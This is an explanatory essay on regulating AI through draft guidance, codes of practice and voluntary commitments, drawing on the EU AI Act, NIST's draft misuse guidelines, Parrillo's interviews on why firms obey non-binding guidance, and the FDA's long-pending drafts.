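# Governing AI by Draft Guidance and Codes of Practice

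## What are draft guidance and codes of practice, and what do they replace?

Governments use draft guidance and codes of practice to try to steer firms without passing a new law. Draft guidance is a regulator's statement of how it reads the law or intends to use its powers, which it publishes for comment before settling its view. A code of practice is a set of detailed measures that firms may sign. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, signing a code gives a firm a way to show that it meets its legal duties. Both are forms of soft law, meaning published expectations that are not binding in themselves but are meant to change conduct. Drug regulators and bank supervisors relied on soft law long before anyone applied it to AI.

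Its attraction for AI is mostly speed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The EU published the final text in July 2024, and the last rules will apply in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. The Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, added one during the negotiations, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

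Developers move much faster. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests advanced models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. By mid-June, according to NIST, another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2, and CAISI had a new model to assess. *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020) uses the common name for this mismatch, the "pacing problem", and lists it among the reasons policymakers most often give for turning to soft law.

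### The instruments in order of legal force

Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University, defines hard law as governance that is formally issued, follows accepted procedures and is binding. Soft law has no agreed definition, and Thierer treats it as a continuum. The table is ordered from most to least legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who may comment | What happens to a firm that ignores it | How it changes |
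|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Anyone can lobby; hearings and consultations vary | Fines or other penalties | The legislature amends it |
| Binding regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | In the US, any interested person, through notice and comment | Penalties, much as for a statute | The agency makes a new rule |
| Technical standard | A standards body, in the EU at the Commission's request | Mainly experts and national standards bodies | No penalty as such, but the firm must prove compliance another way | The standards body revises it |
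| Code of practice (AI Act) | Outside experts, with firms taking part and the Commission's AI Office organising the work | Firms, researchers and civil society groups that join the process | The firm must show other adequate means of compliance | A new drafting round, which the AI Office encourages |
| Final guidance | The regulator | Whomever the regulator invites | No penalty for the departure itself, but the regulator may think the firm has broken the underlying law | The regulator reissues or withdraws it |
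| Draft guidance | The regulator | Usually anyone, until a set date | As for final guidance, except that the regulator has not settled its view | The regulator revises, adopts, shelves or withdraws it |
| Voluntary commitment | The firm, alone or with other firms or a government | Nobody has a right to | Criticism; no regulator can directly enforce it | The firm rewrites or drops it |

The order reflects only legal force. A document without legal force can still be binding in practice, meaning that firms feel unable to ignore it, and this can be true of a draft as well as a final text.

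Harmonised standards rank above codes because authorities must presume that a firm following such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirement, and codes give no such presumption. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents its code for general-purpose models as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but had not requested any standard for those models by October 2026. Before July 2026, the Commission could give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that option from Article 56, which now leaves the Commission to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

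Softer instruments are not necessarily quicker to produce than statutes. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, the applications that carry the AI Act's heaviest duties. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The legislature was faster. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025 and that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Parliament and the Council gave the late standards as one reason for the change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards bodies, because delaying a requirement is easier than writing one, and much of the amendment postponed or eased existing duties.

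Outside the countries where the leading developers are based, AI governance relies mostly on soft instruments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compiles provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Precise definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least legal effect.

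### Why US agencies can skip notice and comment

In the United States, an agency must follow more procedure to make a binding rule than to issue guidance. A binding rule must normally go through notice and comment, a process Congress established in the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act* (section 553). The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, citing its legal authority and giving the substance of the proposal or the issues it raises. It then invites written data, views and arguments from the public. After considering them, it adopts the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, and it must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

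Section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy". Suppose a statute required AI developers to take reasonable security measures. An agency would be issuing an interpretative rule if it announced that it reads "reasonable" to include encrypting the files that hold a trained model, and a statement of policy if it announced that it will inspect the largest developers first. In theory neither announcement adds a duty, so to punish a developer, the agency would still have to show that the developer had broken the statute.

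In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo recounts the usual justification for the exemption, which is that agencies may issue guidance with little procedure because it does not bind people in the way that regulations do. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Parrillo (2018) described a consensus that policy statements are non-binding by definition, but found usage less consistent for interpretative rules. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out a practical benefit of giving agencies latitude to issue policy statements, which is that it can increase public knowledge of their priorities. An agency that had to run a full rulemaking each time it explained itself would probably explain itself less, and firms would learn its views one enforcement case at a time. The Service also notes a drawback, which is that agencies may effectively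 bind the public without having asked for comment.

In a memorandum to agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2019) said that they may use guidance to interpret existing law or explain how they intend to enforce it, but never to establish new positions that they treat as binding. These uses are hard to distinguish in practice. Levin, in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, suggests that disputes over the exemption may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts.

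Agencies publish draft guidance even though the Act does not require comment on it, partly out of habit and partly because of presidential policy. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, observed in its Recommendation 76-5 that many agencies often used notice and comment for guidance without being obliged to. OMB's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) later set procedures for significant guidance. If the guidance is also economically significant, the agency must publish a draft, take comments and respond to them, according to *Good Guidance Practices and Other Regulatory Management Reforms*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A US firm's chance to comment on a draft therefore usually depends on an agency's choice or a White House instruction, either of which a later administration can reverse.

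An agency can issue even a binding rule without notice and comment if it finds "good cause", for instance because the procedure would be impracticable or unnecessary. In 2025 OMB directed agencies to rely on that exception when repealing regulations that are "facially unlawful", as National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) reported.

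### The life of one draft

On 26 July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI, issued a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models". These are general models that people could use for serious harm as well as for useful work. The institute took comments until 9 September, about six weeks. On the same day as it issued the draft, NIST finalised three other AI documents that it had released as drafts earlier that year, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), so a draft could become final within months.

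More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) objected that nobody could yet measure some of the risks well. It asked the institute to supply any technical guidance that existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also thought the draft treated dual-use models as more alike than they are.

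The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists the changes. The institute added three appendices, which cover ways of evaluating models, chemical and biological misuse, and cybersecurity. It put more weight on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. It also adapted the text for developers of open models and added advice for firms in the supply chain other than the model's developer.

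Commenters on different sides saw their recommendations reflected in the result. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the advocacy group's earlier feedback, then asked for five more, beginning with risk thresholds. NIST's own list includes the expanded supply-chain advice that the Center praised, which is a useful check because groups like to advertise their successes.

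The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and the document seems not to have progressed since. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article updated in March 2026, still described it as a draft, and as an active initiative as of August 2025. CAISI has meanwhile published later documents in the same series, including NIST AI 800-4. A developer that based its testing on the January 2025 text would have had no final version to check it against a year later.

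### When soft law really takes the place of a statute

Most of these methods do not govern by guidance or codes "rather than statute", though people often describe them all that way. The test is what would remain if the guidance or code no longer existed.

Some draft guidance interprets an existing statute. In 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk and on the AI Act's transparency duties, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the Commission withdrew both drafts, firms would have the same duties but would know less about how the Commission interprets them. A firm that disagrees with the Commission can defend its own reading of the Act, but it cannot argue that the Act does not apply because the guidelines are only a draft.

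A code of practice under the AI Act, by contrast, gives firms a way to show that they comply. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the code for marking and labelling AI-generated content that signatories may benefit from a streamlined way to demonstrate compliance, and that future enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the code. Firms that don't sign have the same statutory duties but must find their own evidence of compliance. The EU's code for general-purpose models works on the same principle.

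Voluntary commitments do not rest on any legal duty. When a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and no statute requires such tests, the promise is the only requirement. Schwab and colleagues left voluntary industry commitments out of their count of governance provisions for a related reason, which is that the firms issuing them have no mandate to govern. The phrase "rather than statute" is strictly true only of these commitments. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is similar, even though a government body wrote it, because it consists of voluntary guidelines and does not explain any duty that developers already owe.

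### The case for the method and the case against it

Supporters' first argument is speed. The AI Safety Institute went from its first draft to its second in under six months, including time for comments, and needed no vote in Congress. Drafting in rounds also lets officials publish a text, hear from the people who would have to apply it, and correct it before anyone faces a penalty. Developers and outside researchers have much of the necessary knowledge, and a legislature might hear a complaint like SIIA's about unmeasurable risks only after the law had passed. Thierer adds that soft law should be judged against the realistic alternative, which in many cases may be no governance at all. That argument is strongest where a legislature is deadlocked, and weaker where a statute already exists and the question is who should fill in the details.

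Critics respond that much of the speed comes from skipping the steps that hold officials accountable. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, says agencies can issue guidance faster and in far greater volume, but with far less accountability. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues that guidance lets agencies bind the public without adequate notice or public input. Firms must also guess whether a draft will become final and whether departing from it will count against them later. People who want stricter AI safety rules worry instead that soft requirements are too easy to drop. President Biden revoked the executive order behind OMB's 2019 memorandum on his first day in office, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment by editing its website.

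## Why do firms follow a document that does not bind them?

A firm does not break the law just by departing from guidance, yet many firms treat guidance as if it were law. The fullest evidence on why comes from Parrillo, a Yale law professor who interviewed 135 people about US federal guidance between September 2016 and July 2017. About a quarter were career officials in federal agencies, and almost half worked in industry. Most of the rest came from unions and other non-governmental organisations. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on court cases, although only a tiny fraction of guidance reaches a court.

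Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed no fixed list of questions. Parrillo began with contacts of ACUS, the body that commissioned the study, asked them who knew about guidance from experience, and then asked those people for more names. This is a sensible way to learn how a little-studied practice works, but it cannot show how common any behavior is. Because the sample started from well-connected insiders, it probably included few people who run small firms. Nearly half of the interviewees were experts on two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study covered eight fields of regulation, none of them AI. Of the 100 interviewees who worked outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked inside one. They knew both sides, but many now earned their living advising firms on how to deal with regulators.

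Parrillo concluded that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that the pressure varies a lot between fields and seldom comes from officials who set out to coerce anyone. On that last point he was responding to Robert Anthony, who argued in a 1992 article, the most cited work on the subject, that agencies often used guidance to bind firms deliberately. Parrillo attributed most of the pressure to the regulatory schemes that Congress created. If he is right, telling officials not to coerce firms will change little, because firms would feel the pressure anyway.

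### The four incentives

Firms are under the most pressure to follow guidance when they need the agency's permission to sell something. A company cannot market a new drug until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective, and designing the drug and its studies can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that applicants should be grateful for guidance, since without it they might spend $100 million on a study that the agency would not accept. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance "with almost no exceptions", because approval is discretionary and the draft is the FDA's latest thinking. The same official said that in other dealings with the FDA, companies decide whether to follow a draft based on what it would require and how much risk they can tolerate.

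Permission matters more to a firm when it is valuable and uncertain, when reapplying is expensive, and when the agency can take its time. The prospect of delay alone can lead a firm to follow guidance. Carmakers need the EPA to certify the exhaust emissions of each new model, and a former senior EPA official pointed out that a company could sue over a five-year delay but not over a delay of one or two years, which is long enough for a competitor to get ahead. Pulp and paper mills also need EPA permits, but a mill that applies for renewal on time can keep operating under its old permit until the new one arrives. The mills argue with the EPA in ways that carmakers do not. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the EPA registers their product. After that, they can refuse, because the agency can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding.

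Banks follow guidance mainly to stay on good terms with their supervisors. Examiners from one agency or another visit a typical bank about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that no bank complies with all of them all the time, so a bank wants examiners to treat its mistakes as honest ones. A former senior Federal Reserve official said that when an examiner asks about guidance, a bank should never reply that it is only guidance. This deference has limits, and banks sometimes respond only after supervisors have pressed them. An interviewee who had worked in consumer finance thought a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify a quarrel with the regulator, but one worth $100 million might.

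Drug companies also value their relationship with the FDA, because a company with thirty approved products will need the agency's goodwill repeatedly. Several interviewees thought that companies exaggerated the danger of retaliation, though a mistaken fear can change conduct as much as a justified one. There is some evidence that goodwill benefits firms at the EPA. Parrillo cites a statistical study covering 1993 to 2003 in which firms that reported their own breaches of the Clean Air Act later received fewer inspections, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between firms.

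Most employers have no such relationship with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. It has so few inspectors that they would need about a century to visit every employer in its territory. A different agency inspects each mine four times a year. A former official who worked at both agencies said that mine operators knew their inspectors personally and received guidance all the time, whereas most employers only hear about OSHA.

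Firms also follow guidance because of the staff who deal with it from day to day. In drug companies, these are the regulatory affairs staff, who usually trained in science or engineering and whose job is to keep the company credible with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, who headed a law firm's FDA practice, said that these staff see guidance as "the law" and regard a disagreement with the agency as a failure. A company's lawyers might be more willing to object, but often nobody asks them. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember a colleague ever asking her whether the company could decline to follow guidance.

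Compliance officers have a similar influence in banking and health care. Their numbers have grown since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged firms to set up compliance programmes. There is less evidence for this influence than for that of approvals or bank examinations, because companies do not publish who makes these decisions, and Parrillo calls for more research. Small firms often have no compliance staff, although some get the same effect by hiring a specialist. For example, many medical practices use billing companies that closely follow the guidance of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In workplace safety, this incentive is weak even in some big companies, whose safety specialists may know more than OSHA does and so feel freer to question its guidance.

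A firm that needs no approval and has no continuing relationship with a regulator may still fear a single enforcement action. It will weigh the chance that the agency notices, the cost of an investigation, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. Health care providers have the most to fear, since the government can exclude them from Medicare and other federal programmes. Between 2001 and 2013, three hospitals in Chicago and Miami closed soon after being excluded. A lawyer and former senior federal official said the threat was "hanging over" every firm, and that officials who made it might be bluffing but nobody could tell. Providers therefore settle rather than risk a ruling, and the agency's guidance is likely to strongly influence the terms.

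Enforcement gives firms much less reason to follow guidance where penalties are small or cases are hard to win. OSHA's fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. The Federal Trade Commission sued about twenty-five fraudulent debt-settlement businesses one by one while many others kept operating. Its former head of consumer protection said this changed only when the Commission adopted a binding rule, which let it bring cases quickly. The courts seem to matter less to firms than lawyers might expect. Scores of interviewees explained why firms follow guidance, but only four mentioned that a judge might defer to the agency's reading of the law.

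The study's most convincing comparison is between two groups of firms under the same regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees about 150 large banks and more than 15,000 other businesses, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. The banks expect regular examinations, need permission to merge or open branches, and nearly all employ compliance officers. Most of the other businesses have none of these reasons to follow guidance. A former senior official at the Bureau said that banks usually act on guidance, while the other businesses are more resistant and often hope the agency will never find them. Large mortgage servicers fit the pattern too, since the Bureau examines them often and they behave more like banks.

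### Why agencies apply guidance rigidly

Firms would feel less pressure to follow guidance if agencies readily granted exceptions, which in principle they should be willing to consider. Parrillo found that many agencies are reluctant to grant them, often because other firms object. When one refrigerator manufacturer ran a required energy test more leniently than its rivals did, the rivals protested, and the Department of Energy issued guidance to make everyone run it the same way. Adam Kushner, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that even if they found the agency's penalty policy arbitrary, it was equally arbitrary for everybody. Members of Congress, journalists and NGOs also watch for favouritism. Each exception also encourages other firms to ask for one.

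Parrillo prefers what he calls "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing, publishes the explanation and treats later firms in the same position the same way. This deals with most of the complaints about favouritism, but it takes staff and time. A former FDA lawyer said that the office reviewing new drugs could be more flexible than the office reviewing generic ones, which had roughly ten times as many applications and tended to work through a checklist. Another interviewee had the opposite impression. A senior official usually has to agree to an exception, and has even less time than the person who first refused it. Firms also worry that appealing to a reviewer's superior will hurt their next application, so they often complain anonymously through a trade association.

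Some rigidity comes from habit and training. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre at the time, said that she and others constantly had to correct staff who treated guidance as binding. She said scientists found the distinction harder than lawyers did. Enforcement offices tend to be stricter than the offices that write rules, whose officials are used to negotiating with industry.

Officials sometimes refuse to consider an alternative simply because they are convinced that the guidance is right. This cause is much harder to defend. Parrillo considers it the classic case for making a binding rule through notice and comment, since the agency has already made up its mind. Several interviewees described it, though as only one of many causes.

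### What a draft adds

Final guidance creates all of these incentives, but a draft lets firms respond earlier, when changing their plans is still cheap. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) describes a firm that spends heavily on an application and only then learns that the agency wanted something different. A drug company can redesign a study at little cost before the first patient enrols, but afterwards it may have to run the study again. One drug company executive could see the case for binding rules in the abstract, but preferred to know what the FDA was thinking rather than wait twenty years for a rule.

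Firms may also read a draft as a warning that a binding rule could come later. An official at a public interest group told Parrillo that antibiotic makers had followed FDA guidance on using their drugs to promote animal growth partly because they expected a statute or binding rule with the same requirements. Tim Wu, a legal scholar, has defended informal threats of this kind as a way to regulate fast-changing industries.

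Firms have less reason to act on a draft if the regulator's staff ignore it. The Obama administration published draft guidance on which land the Clean Water Act covers, a question that the Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year. According to an official at an environmental group, the Corps' field staff did not change their practice. They were working from a checklist based on the previous administration's guidance, and any landowner with a stake in the decision could have objected if they had departed from it.

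### When early compliance pays

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a company can spend 2 million now to build its product to fit a draft. If it waits and the regulator adopts the draft, refitting the finished product will cost 5 million. If the regulator drops the draft, waiting will cost nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that the regulator adopts the draft. Building to the draft costs 2 million whatever happens, and waiting costs 5*p* million on average. Early compliance is therefore cheaper when 5*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 40 percent. A company can sensibly comply with a draft it expects to fail if refitting is expensive enough.

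The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation (invented figures, in millions) | Average cost of complying now | Average cost of waiting | Early compliance pays if the chance of adoption exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | 5*p* | 40% |
| If adopted, the text has an even chance of changing, and adapting to the change costs 2 more | 2 + *p* | 5*p* | 50% |
| A firm that ignores the draft has an even chance of a delay in approval that costs it 3 | 2 | 5*p* + 1.5 | 10% |
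| Rivals wait, and the firm that complies loses 1 in sales to them | 3 | 5*p* | 60% |

Changes to the draft matter more when they make the early work useless. If the company had to pay for the full 5 million refit after a change, and the chance of a change was again 50 percent, early compliance would pay only if the chance of adoption was above 80 percent. A regulator that wants firms to act on its drafts therefore has a reason to say which parts it expects to keep. But people who comment on those parts may then conclude that nobody is listening.

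The risk of delay gives firms a reason to comply. The third row is based on the assumption that a firm can suffer the delay even if the regulator never adopts the draft, because staff may already be using it to judge applications. Once the expected loss from delay is more than 2 million, complying is cheaper even for a firm that is certain the draft will never become final. For a product that would earn 30 million a month, a one-in-ten risk of losing a month is an expected loss of 3 million. This is probably why drug companies treat drafts so differently when they are seeking approval.

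Rivals' choices can also affect the chance of adoption, because a regulator may hesitate to adopt a requirement that no firm has shown to be workable. Suppose that the chance of adoption is 50 percent if most firms comply early and 30 percent if most wait. In the basic case, waiting would then cost a firm 2.5 million on average when the others comply and 1.5 million when they wait, compared with 2 million for complying. Each firm does best by copying the rest, so the same draft could lead to general compliance or to none, and one or two large firms might decide which by moving first.

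### What this predicts for AI developers

In the EU and the United States, developers mostly do not need prior approval to release an AI model, so they lack the incentive that makes drug companies follow drafts so closely. There are partial exceptions, since a model built into a medical device may need the device regulator's approval, and a developer that wants a government contract needs the government's agreement, much as a hospital depends on Medicare for payment. But a regulator generally cannot delay the public release of a general-purpose model by reviewing an application slowly.

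The wish for a good relationship is probably stronger, at least in the EU. There are few leading developers, and each can expect to deal with the AI Office repeatedly as it releases new models. In this respect they are more like the large mortgage servicers than an ordinary employer under OSHA. In the United States, CAISI also tests models from the same few companies, but its parent body, NIST, cannot license or fine them, so they have less to lose by disappointing it.

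The behavior of compliance staff is harder to predict. The largest developers employ policy and safety specialists, some of whom will want the company to follow official guidance. But these specialists often know more about the company's models than any regulator does, and they may rely on their own judgement, as did the safety departments that thought themselves ahead of OSHA. Small developers are less likely to have anyone whose job is to read drafts.

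Fear of enforcement depends on having a statute to enforce. A regulator can easily watch a handful of famous companies, but this matters little if they have no legal duty to break. Bad publicity may not make up for a missing statute. In studies Parrillo reviews of how share prices react to news of corporate wrongdoing, companies that harmed their own customers or investors often lost far more in share value than they eventually paid in penalties and damages, about seven times as much in cases of accounting fraud. The loss was only about as large as the penalties and damages when the victims were outsiders, as they usually are with pollution. Many of the severe risks from AI, such as someone using a model to help build a weapon, would also fall mostly on outsiders.

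Some safety measures are also harder to add late than others. A developer can add a filter to a finished model fairly cheaply. Removing dangerous material from the training data may mean training the model again, and records that nobody kept may be impossible to reconstruct. If developers respond to drafts at all, they should respond soonest on training data and record-keeping. They should also be quick to adopt measures they wanted anyway. In the basic case above, if half of the 2 million went to testing the company would have done anyway, early compliance would pay off whenever the chance of adoption was above 20 percent.

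The table turns this reasoning into predictions.

| Setting | Main incentives | Expected response to a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies seeking approval | All four, especially prior approval | Costly changes before the text is final |
| Banks under regular examination | All four, especially the relationship with supervisors | Compliance unless the business at stake is large, in which case some wait for supervisors to insist |
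| AI developers with duties under the EU AI Act | Relationship with the AI Office; fear of enforcement | Cheap changes early, with costly ones close to the date when enforcement begins |
| AI developers under US voluntary guidelines | Weak versions of the relationship and compliance-staff incentives | Cheap or already planned measures, which firms drop if they become expensive |

Evidence could contradict these predictions. If AI developers made expensive changes to fit a draft with no statute behind it, something important besides the four incentives would be influencing them, perhaps pressure from customers or employees. If developers in the EU changed nothing until they faced a penalty, the drafts would have had less influence than the relationship with the AI Office suggests. A company's endorsement of a draft that describes what it already does is not evidence either way. Useful evidence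 would come from companies that changed something after a draft appeared and had shown no earlier sign of planning to.

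## What happens while US drug guidance stays in draft?

Drug companies follow draft guidance more closely than most firms do, and they can wait years for the final version. In the early 2010s the FDA took about two years on average to finalize a draft. It has since become slower, and it never finalized some drafts.

### How the FDA issues guidance

Until the mid-1990s, companies often could not find the FDA's guidance, and officials regularly announced new policy in speeches. In 1995, a lawyer for a coalition of trade associations petitioned the agency to adopt "Good Guidance Practices", as the lawyer recalled in a blog post for the firm Epstein Becker Green (2024). Congress wrote parts of these practices into law in 1997, and the FDA issued a full regulation in 2000.

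The regulation sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 guidance gives the FDA's first interpretation of a law, makes more than a minor change in policy, or deals with complex science or a highly controversial subject. The agency normally publishes a draft, announces it in the Federal Register, takes comments and then issues a final version. FDA's *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024) gives 60 to 90 days as a suitable comment period for most of these documents. Level 2 guidance describes existing practice or makes minor changes, and the FDA can issue it in final form straight away. It can do the same with Level 1 guidance when asking for comments first is not feasible or appropriate, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Schneider's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances without public comment* (2024) reports that industry groups objected when the agency suggested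 skipping prior comment more often.

The FDA's procedure sets no deadline for finalising draft guidance. The agency has separate centres for drugs, for biologics such as vaccines, and for medical devices, and each centre decides whether to finish an old draft or do something more urgent. The agency must answer comments in detail when it makes a rule, but not when it issues guidance. Some commenters asked it to do so for guidance too, and in 2024 it refused because detailed replies could delay final versions. It agreed to describe the main themes of the comments and the notable changes it made in response.

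The FDA's drug centre uses guidance much more than rules. In *Perception and Process at the Food and Drug Administration*, Seiguer and Smith (2005) counted the policy documents that the FDA published between January 2001 and mid-November 2003. Their figures for the drug centre add up to 100 guidance documents and 27 rules, including drafts and proposals. Across the whole agency, the number of guidance documents announced rose from an average of 101 a year between 2005 and 2010 to more than 190 in the 2023 fiscal year.

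The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) forbids the FDA to implement draft guidance, and even final guidance is not binding, so in principle a draft should have no effect on a company's application. But FDA staff need a good reason and a supervisor's agreement to depart from guidance, so a company that proposes something different makes extra work for its reviewer.

Companies planning a large trial have a further reason to read drafts closely. Years before the FDA judges the results, they must choose which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with and which outcome to measure. Many drafts deal with these choices. *The scope and contents of CDER's draft guidance portfolio* (Conti, 2025) found that 60 of the drug centre's 70 clinical drafts set out expectations for specific diseases. A company that waited for the final version of one of these could lose years of patent life.

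### How long drafts wait

In May 2014 Senator Lamar Alexander and three Republican colleagues wrote to the FDA to complain about slow guidance. The agency replied in March 2015 with the earliest figures in the table below, as reported in BioCentury's *FDA reports delays in finalizing draft guidances* (2015). Two months later it withdrew 47 drafts it had never finished, some dating from 1991. According to Mondaq, the agency cited higher priorities, too few resources and the fact that the drafts were now out of date. The newer figures come from the Epstein Becker Green lawyer, who analysed the FDA's public database, and from Conti, who counted the drug centre's pending drafts.

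| Measure | Period or date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from draft to final, drug centre | Guidance finalised June 2009 to June 2014 | 710 days | BioCentury |
| The same, biologics centre | As above | 743 days | BioCentury |
| The same, device centre | As above | 797 days | BioCentury |
| Drafts from before the end of 2013 still pending, whole agency | March 2015 | 171 | BioCentury |
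| Average time from draft to final, whole agency | From 2011, over about a dozen years | Rose from under 20 months to over 60 | Epstein Becker Green |
| Drafts pending at the drug centre | January 2025 | 233, of which 35 were over ten years old | Conti |

The averages understate the delay because they leave out every draft that the FDA has not finished. If the agency published ten drafts on the same day, finished six after two years, and still had four open after ten, the average for finished documents would be two years. Finishing the last four the next day would raise it to 5.2 years. The 47 drafts that the FDA withdrew in 2015 will never count towards any average, although some companies had been waiting more than twenty years for them.

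Averages of this kind can also make the agency look worse when it is improving, because a year spent clearing old drafts raises the average for that year. The rise from under 20 months to over 60 may partly reflect such a clear-out, since the FDA also finalised more documents each year over the same period. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the drafts still waiting in early 2024 included a cluster between four and six years old and at least one more than thirty years old. The lawyer's method may also distort the trend a little, because it excludes guidance that the FDA finalised and later withdrew, which probably removes more documents from the early years than from the recent ones.

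The senators wrote again in 2016 and asked for the median time instead of the average. A median would limit the effect of extreme cases, such as the guidance on when two antibody drugs for a rare disease count as the same drug, which the FDA took almost 15 years to finalise. The agency said it had forgotten about the draft during a reorganisation, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA defends guidance timekeeping but admits one document took 15 years*. But a median of finished documents would still leave out the unfinished ones. It would be more informative to follow all the drafts from a given year and report what share the FDA had finished after two, five and ten years.

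The FDA mostly attributes the delays to limited staff time. The experts who write guidance also review new products, and those reviews have statutory deadlines, so they take priority over drafts that have none. The drug centre's annual agenda lists the drafts it plans to write or revise but leaves out those it expects to finalise, so outsiders cannot easily tell which old drafts are still progressing. In early 2025, a presidential order added another possible obstacle by telling agencies to identify ten policy documents to repeal for each new one. Conti pointed out that the order did not specify whether a draft counted.

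Another reason the agency gave the senators, and one that matters more for AI, is that in areas of rapid scientific development it may hold back a final version until its recommendations "can stabilize". This is sensible, because companies would gain little from final guidance that was soon wrong. But people often recommend guidance over rules because they expect it to keep up with fast-moving science. If the FDA applies this policy consistently, companies in the fastest-moving fields will work from drafts the longest.

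Rules would not necessarily have been quicker. Seiguer and Smith cite a 1992 report by Congress's audit office, which found that 72 percent of the 301 proposed FDA rules it examined had been pending for more than five years. One of their interviewees described a 1995 proposal on criteria for exempting laboratory tests from certain quality requirements. The government never finalised it, and the interviewee thought technology had since changed so much that almost no new test would have met those criteria. An FDA official told them that guidance should be faster than rules but "may take as long" in practice, partly because Good Guidance Practices had added so many steps.

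### When drafts become policy

Besides complaining of slowness, the senators wrote in 2014 that, according to industry insiders, drafts were "increasingly becoming default FDA policy". *GOP Senators Raise Concerns With FDA's Draft Guidance Policies* (Brennan, 2016) reported that their 2016 letter described people who felt they had to follow a draft even where newer science suggested a different approach. The senators also accused the agency of writing to companies about "new thinking" that appeared only in drafts. This is the most serious charge, because it would mean that FDA staff were applying drafts themselves. But the senators were relaying complaints from companies and doctors, which are weaker evidence than a record of FDA staff applying a draft.

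FDA official Thomas Kraus replied to the first letter that guidance does not bind companies and that the agency clearly marks its drafts as drafts. He also warned that without more money, the FDA could finish guidance on time only by issuing less of it. He wrote that this might disappoint companies, since they often told the agency that guidance was useful even in draft.

The Epstein Becker Green lawyer rejects this defence, arguing that a draft exists only to collect comments, so the FDA should take it off its website when the comment period closes. The lawyer considers leaving it there strong evidence that the agency is implementing it, which the regulation forbids. One weakness in this legal argument is that the lawyer assumes the FDA stops taking comments when the period ends, but the agency accepts comments on any guidance at any time. The lawyer's practical argument, that an unfinished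 draft has value only if companies treat it as current guidance, is harder to answer, because Kraus's defence was that companies do find drafts useful. The two disagree mainly about whether companies should use drafts this way.

Taking old drafts down might not help companies. Reviewers would still have opinions about how to run a trial, and companies would have to learn them in private meetings, which would favour large companies that meet the FDA often. The agency considers guidance in general especially important for newer and smaller firms that cannot afford many consultants. But a company that follows a ten-year-old draft is relying on text that the agency has never corrected in response to comments, and it cannot know which parts the reviewers still believe.

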